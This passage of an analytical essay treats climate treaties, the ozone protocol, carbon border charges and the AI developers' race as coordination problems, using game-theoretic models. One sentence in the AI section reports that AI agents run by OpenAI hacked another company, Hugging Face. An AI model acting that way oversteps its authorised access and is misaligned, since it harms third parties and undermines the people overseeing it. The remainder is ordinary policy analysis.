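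Free-riding does not explain this failure well, since the pact would not have required any state to cut anything. It looks more like Fearon's bargaining problem, except that each side in Antalya seems to have preferred no pact to the other side's version, probably because a declaration was worth little to either.

The members did adopt decisions on 36 other items, according to the presidency. They extended by three years a program on helping workers through the energy transition, settled rules for further finance talks and moved the Adaptation Fund fully under the Paris Agreement. Outside the formal talks, about 80 countries signed up to the 35% electricity target. Signing up did not require consensus, and countries that import fuel have good reasons of their own to want the target.

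### Libecap's four factors since 2013

Of the four factors that led Libecap to rate greenhouse gases as his hardest case, two have improved considerably.

Scientists now know more about the harm from climate change. In 2013, the United Nations' climate science panel estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would probably warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. By 2021, it had narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4°C. Researchers can also now estimate, often within weeks, how much climate change contributed to a particular heatwave or flood. This does not necessarily make agreement easier, because these estimates show who is losing and help to show who caused the loss, which strengthens claims for compensation that the largest emitters do not want to pay.

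Monitoring has improved even more, but it helps to enforce a promise only if someone is prepared to act on the information. Climate TRACE (2026), an independent project, publishes monthly estimates based on more than 2.7 million sources of emissions, and EDGAR (2025), the European Commission's database, uses a single method for every country. A government can no longer easily hide a coal plant. Emissions from land use are still difficult to measure, which is partly why UNEP could not tell whether total emissions rose or fell in 2025. Satellites can also detect large methane leaks, but UNEP reported in 2025 that governments and companies had not responded to nearly 90% of its alerts.

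Countries' preferences have probably moved further apart. Cheap renewable energy makes restraint more attractive to oil and gas importers and more threatening to exporters. IISD's *Challenging COP 30 Talks Elude Consensus on Fossil Fuels, Deforestation* cites an analysis of the 2025 conference that attributed the growing bitterness to national sovereignty and "domestic red lines."

The Kyoto Protocol set no binding emissions targets for the developing countries where most of the growth in emissions was taking place. The Paris Agreement includes these countries, but states can still break their promises or leave without penalty.

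Pledges have not become noticeably deeper as scientific and monitoring problems have eased, at least in the latest round. This is only one case, but it suggests that the main obstacles are what states want and what they can do without penalty, rather than those problems.

### Conflict inside countries

In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argue that most of the literature focuses on the wrong obstacle to climate action. In their view, governments adopt or reject climate policies largely regardless of what other countries do or whether a treaty restrains free-riding. For example, most other developed countries ratified the Kyoto Protocol after the United States rejected it. Aklin and Mildenberger attribute this pattern to distributive conflict within each country between those who would gain from climate policy and those who would lose.

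A variant of the ten-state example shows how this could work. Suppose a cut costs a state's coal companies and their workers 3 but saves its electricity customers 2.5, for a net cost of only 0.5. The state also gains 1 from the cut's effect on the climate, so it comes out ahead by 0.5 even if it acts alone, and it has no reason to free-ride. But if the government depends on coal regions for its majority, it may still refuse, even if a treaty ensured that other countries made cuts too.

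American membership of the Paris Agreement fits this explanation well. The benefit the country would get from other states' cuts changed little between 2016 and 2026, but it left twice under one president and rejoined under another. Volcovici (2026) reports in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* that Democratic politicians at the summit promised the country would return "with humility." These reversals are weaker evidence about emissions than about membership, because joining Paris requires little.

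Amanda Kennard and Keith Schnakenberg (2023) replied that free-riding does not imply that states will match one another's efforts. They are right about the basic model, in which a free-rider abstains whatever the others do. Action without a treaty does not refute the theory either, since each state in the smooth example from the FAO cuts 40 of the 400 units that full cooperation would require on its own initiative.

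The Senate vote of 1997 shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. Senators objected to exempting developing countries, which suggests a worry about free-riding, and to harming the American economy, which suggests concern for domestic losers. Industries that expect to lose from a policy have reason to complain about foreign free-riders even if that is not their real objection. Aklin and Mildenberger accept that the two theories often predict the same behavior. Their evidence shows that the free-riding explanation has less direct support than its popularity suggests, but free-riding may still be important.

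### Cheaper technology instead of agreement

Alternatively, treaties may matter less than the price of clean energy. The cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2024. UNEP notes that since the Paris Agreement, solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. Once a clean source is cheaper than a dirty one, a state gains by switching, whatever other states do.

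The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) finds that solar, wind and electric vehicles now meet two-thirds of the growth in energy demand. Total carbon dioxide emissions grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7% in the decade before. Half of the emissions that renewables and electric vehicles avoid are in China, which had no Kyoto target. In Paul's *No Antalya Pact, but Some Signs of Progress Emerge from COP31* (2026), the energy researcher Jan Rosenow says that renewables should overtake coal as the largest source of electricity in 2026.

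Cheap technology has not yet done enough. The Global Carbon Project expects fossil emissions to fall by 0.4% in 2026, but part of the drop comes from oil shortages caused by the conflict in Iran, and it does not think clean energy is growing fast enough for a lasting decline. Solar panels also do little to stop deforestation, and poor countries still need money for sea walls.

Policy also contributed to the fall in prices. German subsidies created an early market for solar panels, and Chinese state support helped build the factories that made them cheap. Neither country needed a treaty to do this, and both hoped to build an industry, but much of the benefit went to the rest of the world. UNEP also finds evidence that climate policies in general have reduced emissions. Technology may therefore be an alternative to a treaty that sets emission limits, but it is not a complete alternative to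 government action.

### How to tell the explanations apart

One way to separate domestic conflict from free-riding is to compare a state's actions with what would be best for it if it acted alone. If a state in the smooth example cuts 25 units instead of 40, free-riding cannot explain the missing 15, because their domestic benefits would have covered their cost. It could explain the other 360, although domestic opponents might block those as well. Many governments still subsidize fossil fuels, which costs them money and pollutes their own air, so they are probably doing less than a purely selfish state would. Estimating this shortfall for many countries would show how much of the problem is domestic.

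If technology is the main cause of emissions cuts, emissions should fall first where clean alternatives are cheap, and at similar rates inside and outside the treaty. Climate TRACE found that emissions declined slightly in both China and the United States in the first half of 2026, and that power plants worldwide emitted less while road transport emitted more. But the closure of the Strait of Hormuz disrupted energy markets in those months, and American emissions had risen by 2.2% the year before. A better test would track emissions from cement, steel and aviation over several years, since clean alternatives in those sectors are still expensive. If treaty members cut those emissions faster than similar non-members, that would be evidence that the treaty itself reduces emissions.

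The best test of the free-riding explanation would change the reward for staying out of climate agreements while leaving domestic politics unchanged. Border carbon charges come close because a foreign government imposes them. If exporting countries respond by cutting emissions they would not otherwise have cut, incentives between states matter a good deal. If they mostly retaliate or send their cleanest goods to the market with the charge, there is a stronger case that domestic conflict matters more.

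## How the ozone treaty made joining pay, and whether trade measures can do so for carbon

Border carbon charges are one of several ways to make it expensive to stay out of an agreement. The best-known treaty to do this is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Libecap notes that 196 governments had ratified it by 2009.

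### The terms of the Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that these gases drift up to the ozone layer and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. A 1985 paper reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957. A thinner ozone layer lets through more of the light that causes skin cancer and cataracts.

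As Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, recounts, the United States wanted a cut of 95% and the European Community wanted a freeze. They settled on a 50% cut by 1998, and in 1990 the members agreed to phase out several CFCs completely. Three provisions affected whether a state would want to join:

- Members must ban trade in the controlled chemicals with states outside the treaty, so an outsider loses foreign suppliers and customers.
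- The treaty took effect only when at least 11 states had ratified it, and these had to account for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption. It reached that point in time to start on 1 January 1989.
- Developing countries could increase their use, up to a limit, for ten years before they had to cut it. A fund also helped them pay for the change, initially with $400 million by Sunstein's account.

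### Why the trade ban needed enough members

The ten-state example shows how a trade ban and a minimum-participation rule can support each other. Suppose treaty members always cut, and each member's trade restrictions lower every outsider's payoff by 0.6. For simplicity, the restrictions don't change members' payoffs.

| Other states in the treaty | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out without trade restrictions | Payoff from staying out with them |
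|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 6 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 | 3.6 |

With trade restrictions, a state does better by joining once six others have joined. If all nine others are members, an outsider loses 5.4 in trade, more than the 3.5 it gains by not cutting emissions. The restrictions therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which a treaty that starts with too few members still fails.

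A rule that the treaty takes effect only when seven of the ten states have ratified it removes the risk of joining early, because nobody has to cut until then. If exactly six others ratify, a state gets 2.5 by ratifying and 0 by refusing. If more than six do, it still does better by ratifying. Ratifying is therefore never worse than refusing. Because any seven states are enough, no single state can demand a bribe for its signature, as it could if the rule required all ten.

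This assumes that members would really restrict trade. With CFCs they had a reason to, because the ban stopped production from moving to factories in non-member states. DuPont, the American company that produced the most CFCs, had warned that production would move. *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Barrett, 2009) counts credible sanctions among the reasons for the ozone treaty's success. Duncan Brack's book on the trade provisions concluded that they did a lot to attract signatories, according to its publisher, Routledge.

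### Would the main producers have acted anyway?

Sunstein puts more weight on American self-interest. At the time, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated what the treaty would be worth to the United States, and what the country would gain by making the same cuts alone:

| Billions of 1985 dollars | All members cut | Only the United States cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | 3,575 | 1,373 |
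| Costs to the United States | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefit | 3,554 | 1,352 |

The estimate depends on a forecast of more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165 and on a low discount rate. In a rough global estimate that runs only to 2060, the benefits are about $1.1 trillion and the costs $235 billion. Neither total is reliable, but even if the EPA had overstated the benefits of acting alone by a factor of 65, the United States would still have broken even.

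On these figures, the United States did not face a prisoner's dilemma. It had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and many other countries cut their use earlier and by more than the treaty required. American companies began to support international controls in 1986, after making progress on substitutes that they could hope to sell abroad. European officials suspected them of secretly developing substitutes.

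But the same figures show that the United States wanted a treaty because cuts by other countries were worth another $2.2 trillion to it. According to the forecasts Sunstein cites, the world would lose 50% of its ozone by 2100 without controls, 49% if only the United States acted and 1.2% under the agreement, so American cuts alone would mostly have delayed the loss.

The substitutes were also partly a result of the negotiations, because DuPont was keener to develop them when it expected a treaty to create a world market. Sunstein accepts that some of the early cuts may also have been made in anticipation of the treaty. European governments had wanted only a freeze, and developing countries did not think cuts were worth the cost unless they were paid to make them. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the members had agreed to create the fund.

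Self-interest therefore explains fairly well why the United States started, and the treaty's design helps to explain why almost everyone else followed. The credit is hard to divide more exactly because the trade ban, the fund and cheaper substitutes all arrived within a few years. The environmental lawyer Daniel Magraw, whose reply accompanied a reprint of Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, also doubted that cost-benefit calculations explain what governments do. DeSombre, in *The experience of the Montreal Protocol*, called the treaty "particularly remarkable, and remarkably particular", which is a good reason to check that conditions are similar before copying it.

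The ozone layer is recovering slowly, because some CFCs stay in the air for a century or more. The 2022 international scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

### The illicit CFC-11

The treaty's monitoring faced its hardest test after 2012. Since 2010, members had reported almost no production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. But in 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, since 2012. CFC-11 has no natural source, so somebody was almost certainly making it.

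In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China. A campaign group had already found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the gas. The Chinese government inspected factories and prosecuted offenders. Two studies published in 2021 found that annual global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, and that those from eastern China had returned to their earlier level.

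The monitoring exposed the cheating, but only after more than five years. In the repeated version of the ten-state example, a leader with an effective discount factor of 0.73 would have cheated if detection took that long. It helped that the culprits seem to have been small firms, which the Chinese government could shut down cheaply. The other members did not need to impose trade sanctions. Rigby and colleagues could not locate the source of the rest of the increase, because few stations were near enough to other likely sources. Carbon dioxide emissions are harder to monitor this way because plants, soils and oceans also release and absorb huge amounts of the gas.

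### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus proposed using a tariff to get states to join a carbon agreement. Members of his "climate club" would each keep their domestic carbon price above an agreed minimum, using a tax or tradable permits. They would also charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of how much pollution their production caused.

He tested 44 versions of the club in a model with 15 regions, combining four carbon prices with tariffs from 0 to 10%. Without a tariff, no region joined at any of the four carbon prices. Even when he started with a club of the countries that had taken on Kyoto targets, every simulation without a tariff ended with no cooperation.

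| Carbon price per tonne | Cut in emissions if all regions join | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | A tariff of 2% brings in every region |
| $25 | 18% | A tariff of 2% brings in every region |
| $50 | 36% | A tariff of 5% secures over 90% of the possible gains |
| $100 | 72% | Even a tariff of 10% does not bring in every region |

In his example of the United States, the carbon price is $25, the tariff is 4% and all the other rich countries have joined.

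| Billions of dollars a year | United States joins | United States stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Climate damage avoided | 10.7 | 7.3 |
| Effect of the tariff | 36.7 | −15.6 |
| Total | 35.5 | −8.6 |

The United States would be $8.2 billion a year better off staying out if there were no tariff, but with the tariff it gains $44.1 billion by joining. Most of the tariff's effect comes from the $36.7 billion that the United States gains by taxing imports from the remaining outsiders. This gain disappears once everyone has joined, and members then stay only to avoid the tariff. A 2% tariff imposed by all the other regions would cost the United States about $10 billion, just enough to outweigh the $8.2 billion benefit of staying out.

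The club breaks down at high carbon prices because the cost of joining rises much faster than the price. Nordhaus assumes that the cost of cutting emissions rises with the square of the cut, so the $8.2 billion becomes about $33 billion at a price of $50 and $131 billion at $100, while the loss from a given tariff stays the same. At medium tariffs, the average carbon price worldwide is lower with a target of $100 than with a target of $50, because most countries would rather pay the tariff. The club is therefore best at securing moderate cuts, and much of the remaining reduction would have to come from cheaper technology.

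Small tariffs can benefit the countries that impose them by forcing foreign sellers to accept lower prices. This gives members a reason to carry out their threat to punish outsiders, but it assumes that outsiders do not retaliate.

### The EU's border charge

The EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism is the nearest thing to a climate club in late 2026. Heavy industry in the EU needs permits for its emissions, and governments have given it many of these for free to protect it from foreign competitors. *A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder, 2026) explains that the border charge is replacing the free permits.

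The charge took full legal effect on 1 January 2026. So far it covers electricity, hydrogen and certain types of steel, iron, aluminium, cement and fertiliser. Importers have to buy certificates for the emissions from making these goods. Certificate sales begin on 1 February 2027 (Silva, 2026, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*), so importers have not yet bought any. Bills will be small at first because the original law phases out free permits gradually until 2034.

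Suppose making a tonne of steel emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide and the EU's carbon price is €80 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Once the free permits are gone, the importer owes €160 per tonne of steel. If the exporting country charges €30 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the importer owes only €100, and the exporting country's government collects the other €60. That government therefore has a reason to introduce its own carbon price instead of leaving the money to Europe.

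Some trading partners have responded in this way. Turkey passed a law in 2025 to create a carbon market, and in November 2026 the EU named that market in its rules for deducting foreign carbon prices (Haas 2026, *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*). China extended its national carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, but it had planned the market long before the EU's charge, so the charge can be only part of the reason. Norway and Iceland, which already take part in the EU's carbon market, will apply the charge from 2027 (Silva 2026, *EU to extend CBAM to Norway and Iceland from 2027*).

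Others have resisted the charge. Russia began a dispute at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2025, India has called the charge unfair, and the United States obtained a promise of more flexibility in a trade deal. But the EU has continued to strengthen the charge, most recently in a provisional deal between its governments and parliament on 1 December 2026 (Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026)).

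The EU's charge puts much less pressure on outsiders than Nordhaus's tariff would. A country that sells 5% of its steel to Europe can send its cleanest 5% and leave the rest of its production unchanged. Nordhaus found that charges of this type do little to increase participation, because most emissions come from things that countries do not export. The United States, for example, exports less than 1% of its electricity. The EU's charge may still spread carbon pricing in a few industries, and the first payments in 2027 will provide better evidence on whether it does.

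### How the shipping framework stalled

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, doubted that strong trade restrictions would be credible or legitimate in a treaty like Kyoto. He recommended separate but linked agreements on individual gases and sectors. The ozone treaty's members later took this approach to hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs but warm the climate. In 2016 they agreed to cut these gases and to ban trade in them with non-members from 2033.

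Shipping seemed a promising sector for another such agreement. It produces about 3% of greenhouse gas emissions, and ports can inspect ships under any flag. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations body that regulates shipping, can also adopt rules by vote. In April 2025 its members approved a draft net-zero framework. Under it, ships that missed their fuel targets would pay, and the money would help developing countries clean up their shipping.

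On 10 October 2025, a week before the vote to adopt the framework, the United States threatened to punish countries that supported it. The threats included sanctions, tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions on crews, according to The Maritime Executive's *Rubio and Duffy Threaten IMO Member States Ahead of Climate Vote*. The members then postponed the decision for a year.

They postponed it again on 4 December 2026. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that most members still supported the framework, including the EU, China, Brazil and small island states. But the members approved a weaker outline as a basis for talks. It leaves the fuel targets open and would let companies comply by investing in clean shipping projects and keeping the returns. Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks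 regulatory certainty* (2026) reports that talks resume in April 2027 and that the rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote, saying that a divided result would have made the rules harder to put into practice. Several delegations had argued that the IMO's pollution treaty does not allow compulsory payments (Ship & Bunker, *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week*, 2026).

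The kind of pressure that can hold a club together can also prevent one from forming. Suppose one of the ten states opposes the treaty and imposes a penalty of 1.4 on each state that joins. Even if eight of the other nine join, the last one gets 3.1 by joining and 3.2 by staying out. It is hard to know how many votes the American threats changed, because Saudi Arabia and other oil producers opposed the framework for their own reasons. But the postponement shows that a majority and a voting rule are not enough if members are afraid to vote.

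### Retaliation, trade law and poorer states

Ordinary retaliation also makes a club harder to start. If each outsider in the ten-state example retaliates by reducing every member's payoff by 0.6, a state does better by joining only when at least eight others have joined, compared with six without retaliation. A minimum-participation rule would then have to require nine members, so any two states could block the treaty by staying out.

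Nordhaus accepts that a uniform tariff would conflict with existing trade rules, so he proposes amending international trade law to allow it and prohibit retaliation. But changing the WTO's basic rule against discriminating between members requires the consent of every member, including those that expect to pay the tariff. The EU has tried to avoid this difficulty by basing its charge on the carbon emitted in making each product and deducting any carbon price already paid at home. No WTO panel has yet ruled on whether this satisfies the rules. A club could also impose the tariff without changing the law and accept the resulting disputes, but it would risk weakening the trade system on which its threat depends. Nordhaus warns that a club is worth having only if its benefits justify this risk.

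Poorer countries have more reason to object, since they have contributed less to the problem. In Nordhaus's model, South Africa joins in only 45% of the versions with a tariff, compared with 83% for the EU, and it is one of two regions that often lose, because its economy relies heavily on coal. Nordhaus would exempt the poorest countries until their incomes rise. The EU's charge has no such exemption, and it also adds paperwork. *CBAM Documentation for African Exporters* (AfricaBusiness.com Editorial Team, 2026) says that a manufacturer needs verified emissions data if its customer wants to avoid the EU's default values. A small, fairly clean factory that cannot afford verification may therefore pay as if it were dirtier.

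Europe could return the money to the countries it comes from, much as the ozone fund helped poorer members. Nordhaus leaves such payments out of his model because they can make a club unstable. If three regions divide a gain of 300 equally, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The ozone treaty combined a trade ban with payments and has lasted, so payments do not always make an agreement unstable. But its fund was small compared with what replacing coal plants would cost.

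### How many states have to agree first?

A club reduces the number of states that must agree before cooperation can start, but it solves the circularity problem only partly. In the ten-state example, seven states can start the treaty, and a minimum-participation rule makes it safe for each to sign, but they still have to agree on a text. Assuming that a tonne of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage, Nordhaus estimated that South Africa would prefer a carbon price of $9, China $14, the United States $28 and the EU $38. Every region would also prefer a weak club to none, so they face the kind of bargaining problem that Fearon described.

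A large economy may be able to start using trade measures alone. Nordhaus estimated that the United States would gain $23 billion a year as the only member of a climate club with a 2% tariff, provided no country retaliated. The EU introduced its carbon border charge without waiting for partners. Smaller states do not have this option, because losing access to their markets would not threaten other countries.

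Clubs also rely for enforcement on a trade system that states have already built for other reasons, so they don't need to create a new enforcer. But this makes their threat only as strong as the trade that members can withhold. If governments raise tariffs for unrelated reasons, outsiders will have less trade to lose by staying out.

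## Competition between AI developers as a coordination failure

Unlike states, the companies that build the most advanced AI systems operate under governments that could bind them all. So far, though, no law limits how fast the companies may improve their systems, and several of their leaders say competition is pushing them to go faster than is safe.

AI developers and the public are all exposed to any one developer's mistakes, whereas fishing fleets share a stock that they use up. A developer that cuts its safety work keeps the savings and the benefits of an earlier release, while part of the added risk falls on its rivals and the public. In the summer of 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the incident did little damage, but that a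 more capable group of agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe.

A Coasean bargain is unlikely to solve this coordination failure. Billions of people bear the risk but can't take part in the negotiations, and a company that caused a catastrophe could pay for only a small part of the harm. People also agree less about how much to restrain AI development than about how much to restrain pollution, because delaying AI harms people too. Amodei, for example, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

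### How a race erodes safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out the best-known model of the problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

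A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *d* raises its chance of winning by *d*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to an equally careful rival. But it also makes its own AI less safe in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. The two effects balance at

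*s* = *μ*/(*ne*),

or at full safety if this is more than 1.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1)). If everyone's capability is public, the outcome depends on the leader's lead over the second team, Δ. The second team could overtake by cutting its safety to just under *s* − Δ, but it prefers to let the leader win if *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ. The leader can therefore keep its safety as high as Δ/*e*, capped at 1.

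With *μ* = 1, these formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **5 teams, *e* = 0.5** | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| **2 teams, *e* = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **5 teams, *e* = 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |

When two teams have no information and an enmity of 1, each expects a payoff of 0.25. Each would expect 0.5 if both chose full safety, so their competition is a coordination failure.

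Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that more teams, more enmity and more information all tend to increase the danger. The findings on teams and information have exceptions. When enmity is 0.5, teams that know only their own capability take more risk than teams that know everyone's. But for two teams with an enmity of 1, if capability matters twice as much (*μ* = 2), the risk is 33% when they know only their own capability and 42% when they know both. A third team can also make the race slightly safer if enmity is below 1/7 and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then likely to be more capable and can afford more safety. In every row of the table, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, which counts against the hope that openness between rivals will make a race safer.

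### When racing does not pay

A later model by Tan (2025) adds money and timing. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) restates it. A company can pay *I* to release a powerful AI first, or let a rival do so. The AI is safe with probability *π*. If it is safe, it is worth *V*, and the follower gets a share *S* of that value. If it isn't, both companies lose *D*.

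Suppose *I* = 10, *S* = 25%, *π* = 80% and *D* = 100. The expected payoffs are then:

| Value of the AI | Company that releases first | Company that follows |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −18 | −16 |
| 40 | −6 | −12 |
| 60 | 6 | −8 |

At a value of 20, neither company wants to go first, while at 60, going first is profitable. At 40, a company expects to lose 6 by releasing its AI, but it does so anyway because it would lose 12 if its rival released first. Both would be better off waiting. In this example, the harmful range runs from 25 to 50.

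The expected loss from a disaster doesn't affect which company wants to lead, because it falls on both of them. It affects only whether the race is worth running at all. The harmful range disappears if

*D* ≤ *IS* / [(1 − 2*S*)(1 − *π*)].

In the example, no company would rush to release an AI at an expected loss if the loss from a disaster fell from 100 to 25, or if the follower's share rose from 25% to 40%. Windfall clauses, under which the winner of the race promises to share its gains, are meant to raise the follower's share. If the winner takes everything, any risk of disaster creates a harmful range.

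How much the second company gets therefore matters. *Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and technology companies developing AI. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues review 43 games and report that several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time. That would make sharing the gains more realistic, although a game's outcome depends a good deal on its designers' assumptions.

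### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

News reports often call the AI companies' position a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios did in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The term applies only if racing is the better choice for each company whatever the others do.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026; first posted in December 2025) tests this claim against five conditions. There must be several independent actors, each must face a choice that can harm the others, each must do better by defecting whatever the others do, all must prefer general cooperation to general defection, and agreements must be hard to enforce. Dasdan also scores how strongly each condition holds in different cases. Transformative AI governance gets the highest total, above climate change, nuclear weapons and bank runs.

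Dasdan derives an exact condition under which companies that compete on output all expand production even though they would be better off if all held back. For AI, Dasdan argues only that the same structure applies if the payoffs satisfy certain inequalities. The crucial condition is that racing leaves a developer better off whatever the others do, and Dasdan relies on judgment for this. The paper's theorems and the arithmetic behind its scores have computer-checked proofs, but these can't show that the scores are right.

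A small example shows how easily the answer can change. Two developers share a market worth 100. If they move at the same pace, each gets 50. If only one races, it gets 80 and the careful one gets 20. If either races, there is a 10% chance of a disaster that costs each developer *X*.

| | Other is careful, *X* = 200 | Other races, *X* = 200 | Other is careful, *X* = 400 | Other races, *X* = 400 |
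|---|---|---|---|---|
| **This developer is careful** | 50 | 0 | 50 | −20 |
| **This developer races** | 60 | 30 | 40 | 10 |

If a disaster causes a loss of 200, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is 400, it is an assurance game, and a developer will be careful if it is at least 75% sure that the other will be. The game changes from one to the other at a loss of 300. If each racing developer instead added a separate 10% to the risk, a loss above 300 would make caution the better choice whatever the other did, and there would be no dilemma.

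A company can't lose more than it is worth, so if only money counts, it is probably in the prisoner's dilemma. But the people who run it could lose their lives and their families, so they may be in the assurance game.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that races usually developed in their AI simulation games. Companies often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally, and teams usually cooperated only after governments stepped in. These findings come from the recollections of three game leaders, and the players had no real companies to lose, so the games can't show which payoffs real developers face.

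### Could four executives simply agree?

The AI researcher Katja Grace thinks people exaggerate the difficulty of coordinating. In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), she points out that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei all say that AI poses a huge risk, yet apparently cannot stop racing. If these four rich, clever and well-connected men decided together to pause, she asks, would they really fail to win over the other people they needed or to work out how to enforce the pause? She also asks whether they would really fail to persuade China's leader, whom they could presumably telephone.

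This strongly challenges explanations of the race that rely on game theory alone. If the four mean what they say, they are in something like the assurance game, and four people are few enough to talk to one another.

One possible reply is that AI developers don't all want what Grace assumes they want. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that careful developers can make the risks very small, and that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Someone who thinks this can fear the technology and still prefer to build it. In the race model's terms, such a person has high enmity towards some competitors.

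Developers may also disagree about the terms of a slowdown. A slowdown helps to preserve the companies' current positions, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race he wants to slow. A company in second place might accept a slowdown only after it had caught up. This is Fearon's bargaining problem, and it remains even when all the developers sincerely want to slow down.

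The reply that executives have to answer to investors is weaker, because OpenAI's leaders evidently had some freedom. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*), but OpenAI put off its sale for the year while it worked on safety.

Events have partly supported Grace, since agreeing in principle was as easy as she suggested. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September 2026. But the companies have not published an agreement on how much each must slow down.

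### What makes a deal between companies costly

The transaction costs come from the law and from what the companies cannot see or show one another. The number of companies is not the obstacle, since four companies form only six pairs.

American competition law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that an agreed "developmental pause" might count as such a limit. A company that pauses on its own faces little legal risk, but a contract requiring several companies to stop certain research whenever one company's model fails a danger test would be legally riskier, though also more useful.

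AI developers that coordinate on pace risk antitrust lawsuits. TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* reports that four paying users filed a proposed class action in California on 18 September, six days after the four companies endorsed a slower pace. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one. In an assurance game, each side reassures the other through public statements, but here those statements are also evidence for the plaintiffs.

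AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. Law360 reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that the Trump administration used that term for the request, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it a ruse. Hanley and Rao have reason to be suspicious, because a joint slowdown could save the companies a great deal of money on computers and protect them from each other's competition even if it did nothing for safety. States in a climate treaty have no comparable way to profit at their citizens' expense.

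The companies may not need an antitrust exemption for much of what they want to do. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Shared tests and incident reports are probably easier to defend than a shared limit on the pace of development. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking experts, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), whether existing law could handle an agreement to slow down.

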